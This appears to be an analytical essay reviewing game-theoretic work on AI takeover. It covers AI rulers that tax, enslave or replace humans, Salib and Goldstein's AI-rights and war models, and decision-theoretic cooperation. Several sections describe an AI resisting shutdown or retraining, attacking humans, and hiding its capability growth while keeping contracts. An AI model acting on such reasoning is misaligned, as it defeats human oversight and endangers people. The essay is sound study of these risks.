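An AI that taxes humans might limit its own power by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a maximum share, because humans who trust the limit would produce more. If it enslaved humans instead, Thompson expects it to feed them, educate them and give them medical care as far as that increased their output. He presents this as protection against gratuitous cruelty, a much lower standard than most people have in mind when they ask whether humans and AI could cooperate.

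### Paying in advance

In the last situation, the AI has only one chance to take from humans. This could happen if many AIs each have a weak hold on the same zinc. None of them can then count on future income from it, and any stockpile will attract thieves.

Humans respond by producing only enough to live on. Raiding them is then not worth the AI's time, and since it can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced, it has to pay for it in advance. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 50 to the AI, and ignoring humans and doing something else is worth 40. The AI will pay in advance if it values a delayed delivery at least 80 per cent as much as an immediate one. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who stay poor but keep what they have.

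This is the least convincing of the four cases. The AI can steal only what already exists, but with overwhelming force it could also threaten to kill humans unless they make more zinc. Thompson discusses forced labour only for an AI with a long-term interest in its slaves. It's also unclear why the AI couldn't take its payment back, unless it paid with something humans had already used up, such as a course of medical treatment.

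He also changes the AI's ranking of its options. When the AI has rivals nearby or is the sole ruler, it gains more from robbing a depleted economy than from trading with a healthy one. In the one-shot game, it gains more from trading than from robbing people who live at subsistence. The new ranking could be right if such people have much less to steal, but without the change the AI would rob them instead of paying them.

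Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: humans can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. The second and third conditions are less independent than this suggests. An impatient AI with rivals takes everything in the first period and humans flee only afterwards, so being able to leave protects them from later thefts but not from the first. That protection helps only if they survive the first theft. Thompson's games don't model the risk that they won't, because he measures human losses in zinc and no player can kill everyone.

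The sole-ruler case also assumes that the tax, T, is larger than s, the AI's income after it has plundered. In other words, it assumes the AI gets more from taxing living, working humans than it could get from their land, energy and matter without them.

### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote about comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is far more productive at everything. Hall's case for trade relies on the same principle.

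David Ricardo formalised the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at every task but leaves the bobbin winding to the apprentice, because winding would take the master away from the loom and the apprentice's time is worth less.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the principle to a human and an AI that both make hamburgers and cat videos, with costs in joules of energy:

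| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI | 5 | 20 |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the human at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos. But to make a video, the AI gives up four hamburgers, while the human gives up only one. Both therefore benefit if the human trades a video for between one and four hamburgers. At two hamburgers per video, the human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

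The arithmetic of comparative advantage is sound, but it compares trade with having no contact. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that the theorem assumes both sides can choose to be left alone. The theorem doesn't rule out that one side could do even better by killing the other and taking its property.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes a similar point using Ricardo's own example, in which England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. Suppose a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator still has a reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what the dictator wants. Horses were in the same position as the conquered Portuguese when cars arrived. They had never agreed to trade their labour for hay, and they couldn't leave when their owners no longer needed them.

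Trade and conquest can also occur between the same two groups. European colonists traded with Native Americans and also took their land. One participant in the LessWrong discussion claimed that there had been hardly any trade, but another called this wildly mistaken. A group that trades with another while the two are fairly equal in strength may stop respecting the other's property once it becomes much stronger.

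### The cost of keeping a human alive

The example leaves out the energy a person needs to stay alive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts this at 100 watts, or 8.64 million joules a day. If a person could somehow put all of it into cat videos, they would make 864 a day. The AI saves 10 joules on each one it buys, or 8,640 joules a day. If it took the person's energy supply instead, it would gain 8.64 million joules a day, a thousand times as much and enough to make 432,000 videos.

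Enslaving the human wouldn't keep them alive either. Even if the AI took the 864 videos without paying, it would save only 17,280 joules a day, so it would do better to let the person starve and use the energy that would have fed them.

The result would be different if the AI needed 15,000 joules to make a video. The human needs only 10,000, so the AI would want humans to go on making videos, whether or not it paid them. If the AI can redirect human resources without using up any resources itself, humans need an absolute advantage, not just a comparative one. They must be able to make at least one thing the AI wants with fewer resources than the AI would need. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that Earth can produce more from its share than a superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if Earth could.

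Trade becomes worse for humans as the AI becomes more capable. A human product is worth no more to the AI than what the AI would spend to make it or a substitute itself. That amount falls as the AI improves, while people still need the same amount of food.

Redirecting resources does have a cost in practice. The AI would have to overcome resistance, clear the land and build machines. If humans could do serious damage before they lost, as they could against an AI of similar power, the AI would have to count that too. Trade would have costs of its own, such as waiting for people who think far more slowly than it does. Taking all this into account, trade remains the AI's best choice only while

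gain from trade > value of the resources humans use − cost of taking and converting them

where each term covers the same period.

One reply is in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can therefore specialise and trade with them. A commenter objected that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will earn enough to eat. The author agreed, calling the post's argument plausible and supported by history but not a mathematical deduction. The argument also assumes that humans own the AIs and spend the gains on goods that people make, whereas Thompson's AI obeys no owner.

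Thompson's footnote suggests a better reply, which is that the AI may be short of processing power rather than energy. If so, doing mundane work would leave it less time to design spacecraft. Human brains don't use chips, so humans could do the mundane work without using any of that processing power. This seems right while the AI has more land and energy than it can use, and especially while it still relies on people to run its power stations and chip factories. But energy and matter can be turned into chips and robots, and once the AI can build those without help, the food and land that support humans take up resources it could use for more processing power.

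### Taking resources from a region the AI doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who replied to Hall that trade must bring in more than force would, also proved a result about when an agent will take resources at all. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up resources or produce more, which it can spend in any region. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it gives to each region's final state.

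Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live. Suppose it can also extract resources there and recover whatever it uses to extract them, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as it took to build. If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan takes some resources from the human region.

The theorem also covers an agent that cares a little about what happens in the human region. Suppose the most utility it can get from all the other regions is 100 without the human region's resources and 108 with them. If the state of the human region can change its utility by at most 5, the extra 8 outweighs that, and every optimal plan still takes something. If the state of that region could change its utility by 10, the theorem would no longer apply.

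Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants ones in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. Suppose humans live in a region of eight digits that the agent doesn't care about, and there are at least eight zeros elsewhere. Every optimal plan then destroys at least seven of the humans' eight digits. If the agent instead wants ones in the human region, it leaves at most one zero there, so it will probably still erase whatever pattern the humans preferred.

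The theorem doesn't imply violence, because buying zinc from the human region or taxing the region would also count as taking resources from it. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept Waser's argument for cooperation only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The toy universe also differs from Thompson's model in what humans have to offer. Its digits exist whether or not anyone works, and nobody in the human region produces anything, so plunder is the best strategy. In Thompson's model, the supply of zinc depends on continuing human labour, and plunder is often wasteful. The Earth has both kinds of resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about ten times that in plants and other living matter. An AI with suitable machines could collect this energy without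 human help.

Their agent is also a perfect maximiser that knows exactly what its actions will do. They say the model can't show when a more limited system would begin to behave this way, only what it would do if it worked out how. An AI whose goals changed daily, or that never noticed the opportunity, might leave humans alone for longer than the theorem implies.

### When patience favours replacement

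Greater coherence could protect humans from an AI that keeps breaking its own plans. The ruler that chooses between plundering 100 once and taxing 40 per period, with a δ of 0.7, would plunder if it also gave everything after the present period only half its usual weight. Taxing from now on would then be worth 40 plus half of 93, or about 87. Yet the ruler would plan to tax from the next period onwards, because both options would then lie in the future and be halved equally. When the next period came, it would again prefer to plunder. Without the extra weight on the present, it would value taxing at 133 and stick to it.

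Instrumental rationality doesn't make an agent patient, though, because how much an agent cares about the future is part of its goals. It does make the agent better at finding alternatives to human labour, and a patient agent has more reason to invest in them.

Suppose machines could use the humans' land and energy to bring the AI 60 per period, while taxing the humans brings 40. If the machines cost nothing, then under Thompson's formula the AI would tax only if δ were at least (100 − 40) / (100 − 60), which is 1.5. Since δ is always below 1, the AI would not tax the humans, however patient it was.

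Now suppose the machines cost 200 to build and start work in the next period. The AI still gains 100 by taking everything at the start, so replacing humans causes a net loss of 100 in the first period and brings in 60 in every later one.

| δ | Tax humans for ever | Plunder once | Plunder and replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | −40 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 440 |
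| 0.95 | 800 | 100 | 1,040 |

An impatient AI (δ below 0.6) takes from humans, and a very patient one (δ above 0.875) replaces them with machines. The AI keeps trading with humans only if δ is between these values. Thompson argues that a superintelligence would value the distant future, which implies a higher δ. This makes restraint more likely if δ would otherwise be below 0.6, but less likely if it pushes δ above 0.875.

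The range of δ for which taxing is best also shrinks as machines get cheaper. Its upper limit falls to about 0.67 if they cost 100, and the range disappears if they cost 90 or less. A ruler that expects such a fall in price could tax humans in the meantime and spend the revenue on developing the machines. Promising a fixed tax rate would encourage people to work, but the ruler would have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer needed their work. Humans would then have nothing to sell, and would survive only if sparing them took few resources or benefited the AI in some other way.

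## Humans and AI systems of similar power: attack or bargain

Thompson's strongest AI ruled people who couldn't punish it. But an AI that might lose a war with humans must consider what they could do to it, and they must consider what it could do to them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyse this case. Their AI is very roughly as capable as humans. It has goals its makers didn't intend, it can anticipate other agents' decisions, and it could do great damage with cyberattacks, engineered diseases or drones. Humans can't reliably control it, and it can't be sure of defeating them.

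### Why both sides attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company may retrain it or switch it off. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this to an AI whose goals differ from their own. If the AI shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner will want the replacement. The AI has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals while it is off. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner, so the AI has a reason to treat humans in general as a threat. A company that shuts down an AI for its own benefit therefore exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

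Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack the other or ignore it. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides would aim for a permanent victory, because an enemy that recovers can strike back. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

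| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

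The order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gains the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war destroys more when both sides attack. They accept that other games might describe the situation, but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

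The first assumption could fail if each side depended on the other. Suppose the AI ran the power grid and human technicians maintained its data centres, so that a surprise attack would ruin much of what the attacker wanted and reduce its payoff to only 2,500. Peace would then also be an equilibrium. But the payoff from a surprise attack would have to fall for both sides. If it fell only for humans, the AI would still do better by attacking, whatever humans did, and humans would expect this and attack too.

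### Promises, penalties and protection from deletion

A promise of peace doesn't change these payoffs. If the AI believed the promise and held back, humans would gain 2,000 by breaking it. A formal contract doesn't help either, because if one side destroys the other, there may be no court and nobody left to sue. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects humans to destroy it, because it has nothing more to lose.

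Lawmakers could instead forbid companies to delete the AI or change its goals, but still let companies make the AI work for them. Salib and Goldstein model this protection as a transfer from humans to the AI. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting the AI, and the AI gets 1,500 by obeying. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

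This peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so they need more than 4,000 in total. The original game provides 5,000, but if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded only 3,999, no transfer would satisfy both sides, even though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would also find the protection hard to trust, because everything it gives the AI comes from humans, who would do better by taking it back.

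### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Without property rights, the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time. Without the right to sue over harm, people could force the AI to work by threatening to destroy it.

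Without courts, each exchange would be a small prisoner's dilemma. Whoever delivers first may get nothing in return, so neither side would deliver. A court removes the temptation to break the contract by making the side that breaks it pay damages. An ordinary court can enforce a debt of computing time, even though no court could enforce a promise not to start a war.

In the model, each side earns 3 from a completed trade, compared with up to 5,000 from an attack. But an attack ends all trade, while trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. This result depends on the sides not knowing in advance which trade will be the last. If they knew, each would plan to attack at that point, and each would try to attack before the other.

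The calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is too optimistic, because if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Whether δ is that high depends partly on how often the two sides trade. If an AI values next year's gains 5 per cent less than this year's, daily trade for ever is worth about 21,000 to it, but monthly trade is worth only about 700. The proposal can still work, because an economy can produce millions of trades a day, but the trade has to be frequent or valuable as well as long-lasting.

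Even with these rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each player should cooperate if it expects the other to, and defect if it doesn't. They argue that granting the rights would also help with this problem, by publicly signalling that humans intend to trade.

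The evidence cited to show that trade leads to peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But an AI might double its strength in a few months, which none of the groups in these studies could have done.

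### Fearon's puzzle

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational opponents ever fight. War destroys things both sides want, so both should do better by agreeing to divide those things roughly as a war would, without the damage. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's answer to AI.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

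p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to war. The width of this range always equals the share that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, and each side puts its own chances of winning at 70 per cent. Each then expects to get 56 per cent from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between humans and AI. They have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, diseases and poisons don't affect software, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. METR's difficulty measuring time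 horizons above 16 hours is a mild example of the problem.

Rationality alone can't resolve the disagreement, because both sides have a reason to bluff. The AI could prove its strength by revealing a flaw it could exploit in the electricity network, but humans would then repair the flaw.

### A deal that fails over two periods

War can also break out when the two sides agree exactly on their chances of winning. Fearon called this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a particular deal to war but one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

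Suppose humans and an AI have resources worth 1 to divide today and the same amount tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner controls the resources in both periods, but fighting reduces each side's expected share by 0.1 per period. Humans would win today with probability 0.7, so they expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period, or 1.2 in total. The AI expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per period, or 0.4 in total.

If humans keep the peace today, the AI becomes stronger and would win a war tomorrow with probability 0.95. It could then expect 0.85 from fighting, so it would accept nothing less, and humans could keep at most 0.15. Even if the AI gives humans everything today, they get at most 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 over the two periods. They can expect 1.2 from going to war today, so no offer the AI makes today can stop them from attacking.

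Yet some deals would give both sides more than they could expect from war. If humans received 0.65 in each of the two periods, they would end up with 1.3 and the AI with 0.7. But the AI would have no reason to honour this deal in the second period, when its share would be 0.35 and it could expect 0.85 from fighting. In the first period, it might well wish it could commit to the deal. Better reasoning wouldn't solve the problem, because both sides have already calculated correctly.

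Small changes to these numbers would make a deal possible. If the AI's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.9 or less, humans could keep at least 0.2 tomorrow, and the AI could give up enough today for humans to accept peace. A deal would also be possible if war reduced each side's payoff by 0.12 per period instead of 0.1, because humans would then expect 1.16 from war and could get up to 1.17 from peace.

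Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may help build better AI systems. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because opponents whose strength changes gradually may be able to renegotiate. He compares the human position with Israel's in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. In the example, a cap that kept the AI's chance at 0.9 would be just enough.

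Some concessions also change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch has less power in every later dispute, and the same happens to humans if they let the AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because allowing even a limited amount would shift some power to the AI.

### Whether rights would help

Gains from trade can prevent the war in this example. Suppose trade gives each side an extra 0.02 in every period of peace. Tomorrow the AI would accept 0.83 of the resources, because trade would bring its total to 0.85. Humans would get the remaining 0.17 plus 0.02 from trade. Adding the 1.02 they could get today gives them 1.21, slightly more than they expect from war.

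But trade also makes the AI richer, and it could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. If this raised its chance of winning tomorrow from 0.95 to 1, humans could get only 1.16 over the two periods, so they would attack today. Trade would prevent this only if it brought each side at least 0.034 per period. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights they propose avoid the problem of shifting power because trade benefits both sides. The example suggests that this is true only if the benefits are large enough compared with the shift.

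Salib and Goldstein answer the worry about a richer AI by pointing out that, even if it could win, it will attack only if victory is worth more than continued trade. This is a good reason to expect restraint from the AI, but it doesn't remove the humans' motive to attack before the AI grows stronger. In the example, the AI doesn't need to attack tomorrow, because its strength gets it almost everything without a fight.

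Their other reply to the shift is to make an AI's rights conditional on its not using its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. Humans could enforce such limits with fines and confiscation, because an AI that owns property has something to lose. Enforcement would probably work while humans run the courts, the banks and the chip factories, but it would work less well later, when the AI may be strong enough to ignore a judgment against it.

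The AI has to believe that humans won't repeal its rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would lose the gains from trade if they did. They note that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. The comparison is encouraging, but humans don't act as a single player. The company that owns a valuable AI would lose the AI's earnings and receive only a small part of the benefits of peace, so it would have a reason to oppose the law granting AI rights, or to delete the AI before the law took effect.

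An AI that expects to grow stronger can also gain by waiting. In the original example, it expects 0.4 from war today and 0.85 from peace, even if it gives humans everything in the first period, so it has reason to honour every contract and hide how fast it is improving. If humans thought its chance of winning tomorrow would be only 0.85, they would expect to keep 0.25 then and would accept 0.95 today. If the chance turned out to be 0.95, they would receive 1.10 in total instead of the 1.20 they expected. A long record of kept contracts is therefore weak evidence of what the AI will do once it no longer fears a war, and this is a good argument for denying it privacy.

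Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose for AI would stop protecting humans if human work and resources lost their value to AI. They still conclude that the rights, where they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce conflict than to cause it. This is plausible for an AI that humans can no longer switch off safely, but less so for one they can still switch off at little risk, because the rights would give that AI time and money it wouldn't otherwise have.

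### Keeping a war limited

Human enemies sometimes limit their wars by not using poison gas or nuclear weapons, or by stopping at a river or a border. They can do this without a treaty if both recognise the same limits and each can retaliate in kind when the other breaks them. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, calls such limits focal points and argues that humans and AI would have few of them. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

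He suggests deliberately creating focal points. Humans could publish a list that pairs each of their cities with a computing cluster they would destroy in retaliation, or give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. But limits on war can also make it more likely, because in Fearon's model a less destructive war leaves a narrower range of acceptable deals.

### Arguments about a negotiated settlement

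Goldstein wrote the paper partly in response to an exchange on LessWrong between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai. People who expect a settlement start from Fearon's puzzle and argue that war is wasteful and that a very capable AI would see that. They add that powerful creatures often avoid their rivals instead of exterminating them. A swimmer who sees a shark, for example, gets out of the water rather than trying to kill every shark. The comparison has a weakness, because it leaves out that humans are developing a way to switch AIs off.

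Others object that a settlement could be rational for both sides and still be terrible for humans, because the AI has no reason to accept less than it expects to get by fighting. If it has a 99 per cent chance of winning everything and would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of the total through war, it can expect 98 per cent from fighting, so humans can't get more than 2 per cent. Eight billion people would need about 4 per cent of the Earth's land even at the population density of Bangladesh (about 1,300 people per square kilometre), before counting most of the farmland that feeds them.

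When Goldstein posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong as *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one commenter thought that bargaining covered only a small part of the danger. They had always pictured an AI catastrophe as a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. They accepted that AI systems might instead be rivals with vastly superior abilities, but thought that learning to negotiate with humans would be a small part of an ant colony's survival problem. In the paper, Goldstein largely concedes this for an AI with overwhelming power. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, and he restricts his argument to AI systems with roughly human abilities.

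Humans could try to improve their position by making victory less valuable to the AI. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI wants if it took over. In the two-period example, a device that raised what the AI would lose by fighting tomorrow from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower its expected value from war to 0.65. Humans could then keep up to 0.35 tomorrow and would have no reason to attack today. But the device would have to survive until tomorrow while the AI grew stronger and had strong reason to disable it. Humans wouldn't need such a threat if they could read the AI's program well enough to confirm that it would keep its word.

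## Prisoner's dilemmas between agents that can predict or read each other

Two copies of a program, running on separate computers, play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They can't communicate, they won't meet again, and no court will punish them for defecting. But because they follow the same instructions and have the same information, they must make the same choice. They will get 3 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect. Some theorists conclude that a rational agent would cooperate with its copy, and that very rational AI systems might keep the peace without the courts and threats that humans need.

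### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome while holding fixed everything it can't influence. Neither copy can influence the other, so each treats the other's choice as fixed. Defecting earns more whatever that choice is, so both copies defect and get 1 point each.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) contrasts this rule with evidential decision theory, which holds nothing fixed and recommends the act that goes with the best outcomes. One copy's cooperation is conclusive evidence that the other cooperates too. An evidential reasoner therefore compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

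The other player needn't be an exact copy. Suppose that, whichever choice the agent makes, the other player's choice matches it with probability *m*. The agent can then expect

- 3*m* points if it cooperates, because it gets 3 if the choices match and 0 if they don't
- *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m* points if it defects

Cooperating is better when 3*m* is greater than 5 − 4*m*, that is, when *m* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, cooperating brings 2.4 points and defecting brings 1.8, while at 60 per cent cooperating brings 1.8 and defecting brings 2.6.

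In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third rule, under which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, given that everything else running the same function will produce the same output. They compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6,288 + 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. An agent that follows this rule therefore cooperates with its copy.

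The rule also applies to agents that predict each other. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the closed one. An evidential or functional reasoner expects $990,000 from the closed box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictor's model of the player works like a second copy of the player.

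Evidential and functional reasoners choose differently when two agents' choices are correlated for a reason other than shared reasoning. Suppose people in one city tend to cooperate on sunny days and defect on cloudy ones. An evidential reasoner who can't see the sky might cooperate because its own cooperation would be a sign of sunshine. A functional reasoner would defect, since the weather doesn't depend on its reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a functional reasoner would also defect against a causal reasoner, because the two run different decision functions.

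Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to say when two different programs count as running the same function, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests that the theory would need something like a formal account of logical causality. Randomness is a problem even for exact copies. If a program cooperates in 80 per cent of its runs purely by chance, knowing its choice in one run doesn't help predict its choice in another.

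### Superrationality

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Douglas Hofstadter later named this reasoning "superrationality" and argued that players need only know that they have similar mental abilities. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this claim controversial, to say the least. Similar ability is weak evidence of a similar choice. Two chess masters of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, and even an evidential reasoner would defect if the players' choices matched less than 5/7 of the time.

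Critics also deny that the theory whose followers earn more must be the rational one. Wolfgang Schwarz's review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A player who sees a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other will certainly get more by taking both. Schwarz considers taking both rational, even though people who take only one box usually leave with the million.

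That dispute matters less for predicting AI systems than it may seem, because a causal reasoner also has reason to commit itself before it is read. If it can bind itself to take one box before the predictor studies it, doing so causes the predictor to fill the box. In the discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni cautions that an agent may bind itself only where its commitment will affect what others expect, and go on reasoning causally everywhere else. He thinks competition would select against agents that took real losses to follow the newer theories where doing so would not change what others expected.

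### Gauthier's visible dispositions

In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition a self-interested person should acquire before meeting anyone. His "straightforward maximiser" always takes the best available option, so it defects. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would get 3 points each when they met, while a straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1.

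Gauthier thought real people were translucent, meaning that others can guess their dispositions but sometimes guess wrong. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise both defect, and the other half are straightforward maximisers. If straightforward maximisers fool constrained maximisers 20 per cent of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.7 points per game and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If they fool them 40 per cent of the time, straightforward maximisers do better, averaging 1.8 points to the constrained maximisers' 1.6.

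One objection to Gauthier is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate but irrational to act on it once the other player has cooperated. Humans can reconsider after winning someone's trust, but the objection has less force for a program that has removed its own ability to do so. The main difficulty is then whether others can see that the program has done this.

### Programs that read each other

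In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program reads the other's text before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be an equilibrium in such a game even in a single round. In this equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, and they get 3 points each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program responds to the change by defecting.

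In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) calls this equilibrium fragile and unlikely in practice. If one programmer names a variable differently, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but the opponent would be simulating it too, so neither would finish.

Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot uses the standard axioms of arithmetic to search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this using a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which holds that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

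1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose a proof of S exists. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so it will cooperate. S will therefore be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on what the two programs' texts contain, so the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

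Neither program has to trust the other or move first. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements. A real computer can't search for a proof forever, but Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a limited search is enough if the limit is high. If the limit is too low, both programs stop searching and defect.

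FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could have earned 5 points by defecting. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives the points each program on the left earns against each opponent.

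| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost never does, so it is technically cooperating. Nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by infecting friends. An AI might regard humans in the same way if they would release it or keep maintaining it whatever it planned to do.

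No program can be the best one against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that punishes any given feature of a program's text. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Their results assume that agents can exchange programs with perfect reliability, and the proofs might need very long computations. Twelve years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents FairBot as a proof of concept. FairBot is a few lines long, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Nobody knows how to prove what such a model will do in a negotiation.

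### Rewriting one's own goals

An AI could make its intentions easier to read by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that many AI systems would have reason to do so. Bostrom expects agents to preserve their final goals, but he allows for an exception in which an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its commitments. Miller and colleagues focus on that exception.

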